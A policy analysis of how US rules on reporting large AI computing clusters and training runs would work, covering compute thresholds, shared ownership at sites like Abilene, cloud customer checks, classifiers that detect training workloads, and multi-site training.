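A facility report does not show what a model can do. Two developers could each run 10^26 operations on identical clusters, and one could produce a video generator while the other produces a model that finds security holes in software. A regulator would need test results to tell the two models apart.

### Which report comes first

BIS's 2024 proposal covered plans for the following six months, both for training runs and for computing clusters. A developer with a firm plan would therefore have reported its training run in advance, so the facility report would not necessarily have come first, even though a cluster must be built before anyone can train on it.

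The order of the reports matters more when plans change between quarterly notices. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which reported on April 15 that it would buy a cluster on September 1, had no plans for a large training run on October 15. In November it decided to do one, and the run lasted from December 1 to December 30. BIS would have learned of the cluster seven and a half months before the run started, and of the run on January 15, about two weeks after it ended.

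Developers probably don't decide on their most important runs so late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, notes that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, requires months of planning and dedicated hardware. However, a run of 10^26 operations is no longer large for the biggest sites. Colossus 2 would finish one in about two days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, if all its chips could work together.

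Either report could cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data and gave one form of reinforcement learning as an example, so that work would have counted toward the 10^26 threshold. But a developer might have argued that the operations used to generate the attempts were inference rather than training, a distinction that makes no difference in a facility report.

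### From a cluster's speed to 10^26 operations

The order's two thresholds are connected by a short calculation:

time to reach the model trigger = 10^26 operations ÷ (10^20 OP/s × utilization)

A cluster that just met the cluster trigger could produce a reportable model in a million seconds, or 11.6 days, at full speed. At 40% utilization, it would take about 29 days.

A cluster about a third the size of the cluster trigger could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 40% utilization, this would require a capacity of about 3.2 × 10^19 OP/s, or about 32,500 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic.

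This gap between the triggers could have mattered for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, in a Microsoft data center in Arizona. At 40% utilization, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations, so OpenAI would have had to file a model report even at the low end. But even 100,000 H100s fall just short of the cluster trigger at 16 bits, as Colossus did when it opened, so Microsoft might not have had to report the cluster.

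A government that wanted a matching facility report for every large training run would need to lower the computing capacity at which clusters must be reported. A threshold of about 3 × 10^19 OP/s would cover runs of up to 90 days, but a developer could still train for longer on a cluster below the threshold.

### A 90-day cross-check

A regulator who receives both kinds of report can compare them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that governments cannot verify reports on training runs without seeing how companies use their computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that US companies notify the government of both large data centers and frontier training runs, to prevent undetected runs.

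Suppose a developer owns a cluster of exactly 10^20 OP/s, is its only user, and reports one training run of 10^26 operations in a 90-day period. There are 7.776 million seconds in 90 days. At 40% utilization the cluster performs

10^20 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Subtracting the declared run leaves about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, which is two-thirds of the total and enough for two more runs of the same size.

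The result depends heavily on utilization, which either report might omit. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training by two Chinese companies, whose chips match the H100's peak speed but have slower links between them. The table below includes both ends of that range.

| Utilization | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Operations in 90 days | Left after a declared run of 10^26 |
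|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 29 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 35% | 33 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 15% | 77 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.2 × 10^26 |

At 15% utilization, too little compute remains for a second reportable run. At 35%, enough remains for one additional run, and at 40%, for two. Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even harder, because Denain and Wu assume only 5% to 20% utilization for it in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

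Even a large remainder is not evidence that the developer hid anything. The 2.1 × 10^26 operations could have been 210 experiments of 10^24 operations each, or three months of answering users' questions. The cluster could also have been idle for two-thirds of the period, in which case those operations never took place.

A regulator could use peak speed alone to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations only if the declared training exceeded about 6.8 × 10^26 operations, leaving less than 10^26 even at full speed. The cluster would need 87% utilization to do that much training, which is far above any figure in the table except the theoretical maximum. In practice, the regulator would need records of how busy the chips were.

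The comparison is more conclusive when a developer reports more training than its hardware could have done. If the developer in the example reported a run of 10^27 operations, its cluster could not have performed that run in 90 days at 16 bits, even at full speed. The developer must have used 8-bit numbers or other machines, or made a mistake in one of the reports. A regulator could find an unreported cluster this way.

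To explain the remainder, developers would have to report what they used it for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests a breakdown by operations, with separate totals for several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, the company's own use of its models, and use by customers. Its authors expect that companies already track their computing closely to control costs, and that the main difficulty would be sorting jobs into categories. Software could do some of the sorting. But the authors rate the information as highly sensitive, because competitors could use it to learn how much computing power a company has and how productive its research is. Many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024.

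*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would give the breakdown to auditors instead, as anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. Inspectors would then check the reports against what they found on site. It cites one method, sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. These measures would make the cross-check far more reliable, but they go well beyond reporting a cluster's location and speed.

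### How developers divide their computing power

Model triggers miss more of a developer's computing when less of it goes to large training runs. The best public evidence is about spending. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors, that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. It also estimates that OpenAI's final training runs, which directly produced released models, accounted for 9.6% of the R&D spending (Denain and Wu). The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, models that OpenAI never released, and other research.

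Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending and from two more recent sources.

| Company and period | R&D, share of computing cost | Inference, share of computing cost | Final runs, share of R&D computing cost |
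|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | No estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66%, including internal use | At most 27% for paying customers, plus up to 7% for free access | No estimate |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79% | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 95% | 5% | 12.3% |

The periods for the two Chinese companies are approximate, because the last column covers slightly different months from the others. The OpenAI figure for 2025 is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2026 figures for Anthropic are from the company's filing for its stock market listing, as analyzed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. These are the most reliable Anthropic figures, since the 2025 row relies on second-hand reports. But Anthropic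 doesn't disclose how it divides costs between training, research and serving customers, and the "at least" and "at most" figures partly reflect Tom's Hardware's own estimate of free use.

By these estimates, final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's total computing cost in 2024. A regulator should therefore expect even an honest developer to have a large remainder. In the 90-day example, the declared run used a third of the cluster's operations, a higher share than was estimated for any of the three companies. The share could be much higher on a cluster reserved for training than across the whole company.

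Final runs may account for a larger share of the operations OpenAI performed than the 7% they account for in spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

The share that a model trigger catches could also be higher than the share of final runs, because a developer must report a run above the threshold even if it never releases the model. It could be lower because many released models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for much of 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations, which would pass the EU's threshold but not the order's. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably added only 1% to 30% to the compute used for the models they were built on.

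Developers are making more use of their own models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That work helps produce the next model, but most of it would not count toward any model's training compute. A facility report would cover the machines that run this work, but a regulator could not tell from it how many of them the researchers were using.

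### Objections to facility reports

As the cross-check shows, the main weakness of facility reports is that a facility's capacity does not reveal how it is used. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, so a different company gained control of what ran there, but the location, owner and capacity stayed the same. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes both outside customers and businesses that use Google's own models.

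A regulator can still learn from a capacity figure the most that an owner's machines can do, and which site to ask about. That is enough to justify a short report, but not to conclude what the owner is training. A speed figure can also understate capacity for inference, as the H20 shows. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. An inventory based on OP/s would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

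Critics can also argue that more efficient training will make large clusters less important. Omaar's complaint that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models also applies to cluster triggers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. A company can also save computing power by learning from a leader's results instead of repeating its experiments. Z.ai spent about $216 million on R&D computing in one year. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, that sum would rent about 8,000 to 16,000 chips around the clock for a year, far fewer than the order's cluster trigger requires.

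Efficiency is a greater problem for model triggers than for facility reports, at least for the leading companies. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, since its R&D spending on computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The hardware used for experiments during development would count toward a facility report. Either trigger could miss a company like Z.ai. If it rents part of a large cluster, the government might learn that the cluster exists without learning that Z.ai uses it.

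Inference can replace some training too. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might become as capable as one above it if users give it enough computing power for each task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally require 10^26 operations of training but might require only 10^24 if the model made repeated attempts or reasoned for longer. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the order's threshold could finish the smaller run in about seven hours. The developer would not have to report the model, but if running it required a large cluster, the cluster's owner would have to file a facility report.

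Executive Order 14110's cluster clause covered hardware used for inference, as long as the cluster also had the capacity for training. Ansari says the order, the EU's AI Act and the UK's emerging rules do not address inference, which is correct for their model thresholds but not for this clause. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them to use large amounts of inference. This would cover more models, but officials would have to decide which ones qualified, and the government would still lack a list of the machines available to run them.

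A simpler objection is that governments already know who the large developers are. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. Facility reports are therefore unnecessary if the only goal is to identify these developers.

These companies' computing power is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a leaked memo from OpenAI, a competitor, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported spending on computing in 2025 suggests a lower figure, because it was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had between 842,000 and 1,717,000 H100-equivalents, and Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million.

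Facility reports would reduce only part of this uncertainty. They would replace estimates of how much hardware is at each reported site with reported figures, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other owners would have to file most of the reports, and the order's cluster clause would not have required them to name OpenAI or Anthropic as the user.

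## Who reports when one company owns the machines and another uses them?

Executive Order 14110's cluster clause covered those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. That wording is easy to apply to a company that owns its site, buys its chips, runs them and trains its own models. At OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, several companies divide these roles, and it isn't clear which would have had to report.

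### The companies at Abilene

The developer Crusoe is building an eight-building facility at Abilene for the cloud company Oracle, on a campus that belongs to Lancium. OpenAI uses the computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026), two of the buildings were already being used to train and run models in March 2026, and the full site will have about 1.2 gigawatts of power.

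The Abilene buildings average 150 megawatts each. Colossus reached 2 × 10^20 OP/s with 300 megawatts and older chips, so a single building would probably pass the order's threshold if its machines shared a fast network.

Crusoe has another customer next door, Microsoft. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) describes two further buildings for Microsoft, with their own power plant. Microsoft agreed to lease the buildings after Oracle and OpenAI walked away from negotiations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*.

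The table shows how the order's three verbs apply to each company, assuming that Crusoe owns the buildings and Oracle owns the chips. The last row shows what would change if Oracle leased the chips from a finance company instead.

| Company | Role | Acquires a cluster? | Develops one? | Possesses one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Provides the campus | No | No | No |
| Crusoe | Builds and owns the buildings | No | Unclear | Unclear |
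| Oracle | Owns and runs the machines | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI | Rents the computing power | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Leasing firm | Would own the chips in place of Oracle | Probably | No | Probably not |

"Develop" is unclear because a cluster needs a building, power and cooling as well as machines. Crusoe supplies much of this but might argue that it develops a data center and that Oracle develops the cluster inside. OpenAI might count as a developer of the cluster if it chose the chips and the network layout.

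"Possess" could mean physical custody or control over how the machines are used. Oracle has both to some extent. OpenAI decides what runs on the chips but presumably can't remove them from the building. A leasing firm normally gives up possession to its customer, although it still owns the hardware.

BIS's 2024 proposal defined 12 terms, including "company" and "United States", but not "acquire", "develop" or "possess", the verbs that would have determined who had to report a cluster. It also didn't say who should file if several companies qualified. Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could all have reported the same cluster, and BIS might have counted it three times.

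In other arrangements, there might have been no report. For example, a foreign cloud company might run a cluster in Virginia for a US developer, using chips from a US leasing firm. The cloud company would apparently not be a "covered U.S. person". The leasing firm could say that it bought chips and someone else built the cluster, and the developer could say that it only rents.

A company's role can also differ from site to site. In August 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a lease that OpenAI had signed itself. If OpenAI fills that campus with its own machines, it will clearly possess them. A law that assigned the reporting duty to "cloud companies" or "AI developers" would therefore work at only some sites.

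### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

A government might also want to know who uses a cluster, and the cloud provider is the obvious company to ask. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, examines what these companies can learn without reading customers' code or data. It draws on privacy policies and interviews with six providers.

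| Information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster activity | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server activity | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
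| Content of the work | Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally can't see it |

Billing records are the most useful records for measuring a cluster. National Law Review gives a rating of 2,592,000 TPP for a rack of 72 chips of the kind used at Abilene, so an order for 618 networked racks would show that a customer was renting a cluster of 10^20 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Billing records also give an upper bound on a customer's training compute, because providers charge by the hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. They suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of a legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40% utilization, the warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours.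 A customer with 40,000 H100s would reach those levels after about five and eight weeks, and the threshold itself after about ten.

A customer can reach the threshold in chip-hours without training a model that reaches it. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as many operations as its training run, because developers try several versions. A customer whose bill implies 10^26 operations may have used only a quarter to a half of them for the training run.

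A provider can improve the estimate by measuring how busy the chips were. Traffic in and out of the cluster can also indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the work. But some customers rent "bare metal" servers, on which they install and manage all the software themselves. Heim and colleagues note that the provider still controls the network in such cases but has less insight into the servers.

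### Can providers tell training from inference?

A provider that had to report training runs would need to distinguish them from inference. The simplest evidence is the customer's order, since a customer renting tens of thousands of tightly networked chips is more likely to be training a large model than one renting a few hundred. Researchers have also tried to classify workloads automatically from their effects on the hardware.

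In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific computing and video processing. They then trained a statistical classifier to distinguish training from everything else.

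The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Taking the readings did not measurably slow the chips, whereas an alternative based on detailed profiling reportedly makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

The false alarms would matter more in a commercial cloud, where training may be much rarer than in the experiment. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 99 of the training jobs and 303 others, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only its largest customers or by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging a job.

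The experiment also used at most eight chips at a time. A run on 100,000 chips spends more time on communication, and different hardware may behave differently. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one data center chip and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90% but well below 98.2%. Providers would need examples from their own large clusters before using the classifier to report customers.

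Another method measures a chip's electric current from the outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training was recognizable mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks.

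An inspector could own the probe, whereas the operator's software controls the chip's own readings. But someone would have to install the probe on site and probably monitor it continuously, which would be a major intrusion for a duty that otherwise consists of filling in a form. Both studies found that training is harder to recognize when someone deliberately disguises it.

Numerical precision is a simpler but unreliable clue because developers use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. The distinction between the two may also become less useful, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may look more alike as their methods converge.

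For now, a provider can probably identify an ordinary large training run if the customer isn't hiding it. Heim and colleagues sensibly propose that the customer first declare what the cluster is for, the provider compare that with its readings, and people follow up on doubtful cases. An automated flag should not be enough to report a customer to the government.

### The separate duty on foreign customers

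Heim and colleagues explain that Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 called for US cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their services to train a model with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster. The provider would have reported such a run, whereas a US developer had to report its own.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. The rule would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run a "customer identification program". They would have had to:

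- verify the identity of every foreign customer, including small ones;
- find out who ultimately owned the customer;
- check whether the customer was training a model with the technical features that trigger a report;
- report large foreign training runs to Commerce.

Commerce could also have required a provider to restrict service to an account, or to a whole jurisdiction, with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Customer identification had begun as a cybersecurity measure. Egan and Heim trace it to a 2021 executive order in which President Trump told Commerce to make cloud companies verify and record who opened accounts.

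Section 4.2(c) also had a different legal basis from the cluster duty. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. Heim and colleagues point out that this power doesn't extend to domestic customers, and that critics could see a permanent state of emergency as government overreach.

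When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the instruction to require reports on foreign training runs. The 2021 instruction on identifying customers is in a different order, so the revocation did not by itself cancel it.

Section 4.2(c) would not have required Oracle to report anything about Abilene, because OpenAI is a US company. The cluster and model reports would not have had to link the two companies either. If a French developer had rented the site instead, Oracle would have had to report both the cluster and any large training run. The government could therefore have connected a foreign developer to a particular cluster more easily than a US developer.

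### Know-your-customer checks and the objections to them

Egan and Heim proposed checks on both domestic and foreign customers, but only those that rent enough computing power to train a leading model. SB 1047's checks had a similar limit. Egan and Heim took the idea from banking, where banks must identify their clients and report suspicious activity.

The provider would record the customer's legal form, directors and beneficial owners, and the general purpose of the work. It would also ask about sublessors, companies that rent computing power and pass it on to others. The provider would keep most records and report only customers that matched a profile the government considered high-risk, such as a company with unclear sources of funding.

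Cloud companies compete partly on privacy, and some sell confidential computing because it prevents them from seeing what customers do. Heim and colleagues argue that billing and basic hardware data are still enough to establish how much computing power a customer has used. Their argument almost fully answers the confidentiality concern for reports on a cluster's location and capacity.

However, even a plain capacity report can reveal something about a customer. If OpenAI rents all of Oracle's buildings at Abilene, a report of the site's capacity also reveals OpenAI's capacity there. That is a good reason to keep the reports secret, as the Defense Production Act would have done, but not to forgo collecting them, since press reports have already given the site's approximate power.

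The objection is stronger when a provider has to report what a customer is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that confidential computing could help by letting a customer prove a particular fact about its work without disclosing the rest. A developer might prove that a run stayed below a threshold without showing anyone its code. When Heim and colleagues reviewed these techniques in 2024, companies had not yet fully tested them in commercial use.

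Customer checks can be expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. They expect checks to cost cloud companies far less because so few customers rent thousands of chips. These contracts are worth tens of millions of dollars, and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team that already needs to know who will pay.

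This reply works well for a scheme limited to large customers, but it does not justify checking the identity of every foreign customer, as the January 2024 proposal would require. Heim and colleagues note that critics considered those broader checks ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to US providers' competitiveness.

Developers can rent computing power in another country without moving their staff. Egan and Heim acknowledge that strict US rules could drive away customers that particularly value privacy and eventually weaken US influence over the industry. They propose that the US agree on common standards with its allies, using access to US chips as leverage if necessary.

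Heim and colleagues add that a US provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government. This might reduce conflicts with European privacy law. Such conflicts have already led the EU's highest court to strike down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

The November 2026 export rule has weakened the objection somewhat by encouraging customer checks at foreign data centers. Those checks focus on links to China and other embargoed countries, so a European developer might still face fewer questions abroad. A simple inventory of clusters gives customers much less reason to leave, because the provider files the report and doesn't have to name its customers.

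A customer could stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several accounts or providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises inspectors to assume that a provider's many customers may be acting together. A provider can check its own accounts for shared owners or payment details, but it can't see a customer's contracts with other providers.

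Providers could compare customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict this because the lists are commercially sensitive. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information on cyber threats, and they suggest official guidance for computing power too. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others.

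Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run across providers is impractical for the next generation of models. If training such a model takes ten times the threshold, its developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, and few providers have enough chips. The argument is much weaker for smaller runs. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 between two providers and keep both shares below it.

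A duty to report clusters avoids part of this problem, because a cluster's total capacity is the same however many customers share it. But if the work is split over several sites, it is unclear whether they count as one cluster.

### Owner, operator or both

A law could require the owner of the chips, the operator, or both to report. The following table compares these options, using the version of Abilene in which Oracle leases its chips from a finance company.

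| Design | Who files at Abilene | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reports | The finance company | Purchase records and contracts show who owns the chips | The owner may not know how the chips are networked or whether they are running |
| Operator reports | Oracle | The operator knows the location, the network and the capacity in use | The law must define who operates a cluster with bare-metal customers |
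| Both report | The finance company and Oracle | The regulator can find missing machines and missing reports | Two filings, and false alarms when the companies count differently |

Having owners report is attractive because records show who owns the machines. But a finance company might own chips in many buildings under many contracts, and several finance companies might each own part of one cluster. None of them would necessarily know that the whole cluster had passed 10^20 OP/s.

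The operator is better placed than the owner to know how the machines are used. It has to monitor them and their network anyway, and it usually has the contracts with customers. Ansari calls the cloud provider "the natural point of intervention" for rules on both training and inference. A duty on operators would also cover companies that use their own clusters and have no outside customers, as long as the law counts them as operators.

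If both companies must report, the regulator can compare their figures. If the finance company reports 100,000 chips at Abilene and Oracle reports 80,000, the regulator can ask about the other 20,000. They may be in storage, under repair or at another site, or the two companies may have counted on different days. To limit false alarms, the rules would need a common reporting date, an identification number for each cluster and one way of calculating capacity.

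Comparing reports is also less useful when the companies share an interest. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties may have reasons to support each other's false reports. Microsoft, for example, holds about 27% of OpenAI, according to WTOP News. When one company is owner, operator and developer, there is no second report, and the regulator would need inspections, purchase records or whistleblowers to check the company's report.

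The operator should therefore file the full report, and the owner should only have to confirm how many chips it has there and who runs them. The law could define the operator as the company that controls the cluster's network and physical access to its machines. That would make Oracle responsible at Abilene, even if OpenAI managed all the software. If the law didn't cover the operator, as might be the case with the foreign cloud company in Virginia, the chip owner would have to file the full report instead. Landlords such as Crusoe and Lancium would not have to report unless they also owned or ran machines.

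The operator could also name any tenant that rents more than a set share of the cluster, such as a quarter. This goes beyond the order's cluster clause and adds to the confidentiality concerns, but it requires only a name already on the operator's invoices. With that name, a regulator could connect Oracle's report on Abilene to OpenAI's reports on its models.

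## How do the duties apply to data centers that work together over a distance?

To report a cluster, an operator has to know which machines are part of it, and that is hard to determine when a company trains one model at several sites. US officials and lawmakers have used at least four descriptions of which machines count as one cluster, and whether anyone has to file a report can depend on the wording.

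Suppose a US company runs two sites 500 kilometers apart and trains one model on both. Each site has a capacity of 6 × 10^19 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about what 60,600 H100 chips provide. Neither site reaches 10^20 OP/s, but their combined capacity is 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s.

| Text | Which machines count together | Result for the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Those "physically co-located in a single datacenter" with fast links | Two clusters below the threshold, so no report |
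| BIS proposal (2024) | Those "transitively connected by data center networking" of over 300 Gbit/s | One reportable cluster, if the link between the sites qualifies |
| Export rule (November 2026) | Those in "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads | Probably linked, but no license needed unless the sites are abroad and serve restricted companies |
| H.R. 9183 (2026, pending) | Those in a "connected group" of facilities that exceeds 50 megawatts | An annual environmental report, probably for each site separately |

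### What each wording leaves open

The order is the easiest to apply, because two sites 500 kilometers apart are not a single data center. The dispute over precision would matter more than the distance, because at 8 bits each site has 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s, enough to pass the order's threshold on its own.

BIS left the words about a single data center out of its 2024 proposal but kept the phrase "data center networking". In the order, that phrase described the cables and switches inside one facility. Whether it includes a fiber line across several counties is less clear. In its request for comments, BIS wrote only "networking", which would include the line. BIS also wrote that it had "included the technical conditions specified in E.O. 14110", although the text of the regulation had no location condition. An owner of two sites could have read that statement as a sign that BIS had not meant to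 change how distant machines count.

BIS didn't say whether to add up separate links, so it's unclear whether ten 100 Gbit/s fibers between the two sites would pass the 300 Gbit/s test. It also didn't say whether the figure meant installed capacity or the capacity that the company uses for training. A literal reading would make two sites one cluster even if the company used a very fast line between them only to copy customer files.

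BIS also did not address a company that already owned two sites and later joined them with a fast line. The company would have bought no new machines, but the best reading is that it would have developed a new cluster by connecting two old ones.

The export rule sets no minimum connection speed or maximum distance for linked data centers. According to National Law Review (2026), data centers are linked if they share computing resources or workloads. Law firms word the definition differently. Morrison Foerster describes sites that share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole. Katten gives the same list but with "or" before the last item. Holland & Knight describes sites that operate as a single pooled resource, whether connected physically or digitally.

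The difference between "and" and "or" could matter for the two sites. They share the work of training, and each keeps a copy of the model, which is a form of replicated data. But they may not balance workloads in the usual sense, which means moving jobs to whichever site has free machines. They would clearly be linked under Katten's version and only arguably under Morrison Foerster's. A problem with Katten's version is that it might also link two data centers that only keep backup copies of each other's files. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it wants to limit access "through connected cloud computing", which favors a broad reading.

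Each of the two sites has about 960 million TPP, 80 times the rule's threshold of 12 million, so linking matters only for smaller amounts of capacity. If both sites were in Norway and a Chinese company rented 1% of each, it would have 9.6 million TPP at each site and 19.2 million in total, so the operator would need a license only if the sites were linked. Based on WilmerHale's description, the company's two shares would apparently count together even if it used them for unrelated jobs.

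H.R. 9183 is an environmental bill, so it uses electricity as its measure. The phrase "connected group" comes from a summary of the bill in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers facilities on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". Senator Markey's office (2026) announced it as a joint introduction with the House sponsor, Don Beyer.

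The text does not define "connected". The internet connects almost all data centers, so the word must mean something narrower. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Here those words are "contiguous" and "adjacent", which both describe land. This suggests that sites 500 kilometers apart are not connected in this sense, however fast the network between them.

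Whether the two sites count as connected may not matter. Based on the power use of Colossus, each would need about 90 megawatts and be covered separately. Newer chips could reduce that to about 50 megawatts, and coverage would then depend on the meaning of "connected". The bill also doesn't require that one company own the whole group. If two companies ran neighboring facilities of 30 megawatts each, the group would exceed 50 megawatts, but it is unclear whether both operators would have to report.

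### Why distance matters for training

When many chips train one model, engineers can divide the model or the data among them. If they divide the model, each chip holds only some of the parameters and needs results from the others many times within a single training step, which requires the very fast links inside a server or a building. If they divide the data, each group of chips trains a full copy of the model on different examples. The groups then exchange only an update, a list of how much to change each parameter. Dividing the data therefore works much better for distant sites.

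Even so, the updates are large. A model with a trillion parameters has an update of a trillion numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 16 trillion bits:

16 × 10^12 bits ÷ (300 × 10^9 bits per second) ≈ 53 seconds

Conventional training exchanges an update after every step. If a step takes ten seconds (an illustrative figure) and the chips wait 53 seconds for each exchange, they are idle 84% of the time. To finish the exchange within ten seconds, the sites would need 1,600 Gbit/s.

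If the sites exchange updates only once every 1,000 seconds, the same 53-second wait costs about 5% of the time. And if the chips can keep working during the exchange, the line needs to carry only

16 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,000 seconds = 16 Gbit/s

on average. That is about a sixth of the networking figure in Executive Order 14110 and a twentieth of the one BIS proposed.

The delay from distance itself is small in comparison. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers per second in glass fiber, so a signal takes about 2.5 milliseconds to cover 500 kilometers. That delay would be a serious problem for chips that exchange results thousands of times in each step, but it is trivial for sites that exchange an update every few minutes.

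### How DiLoCo works

The difficulty with infrequent exchanges is that the copies of the model drift apart, because each learns from different data. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to handle this in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). The name is short for "distributed low-communication". They adapted federated averaging, an older method for training a shared model on many separate devices, such as phones. DiLoCo works in rounds:

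1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps, without contacting the others. The main experiments used 500 steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
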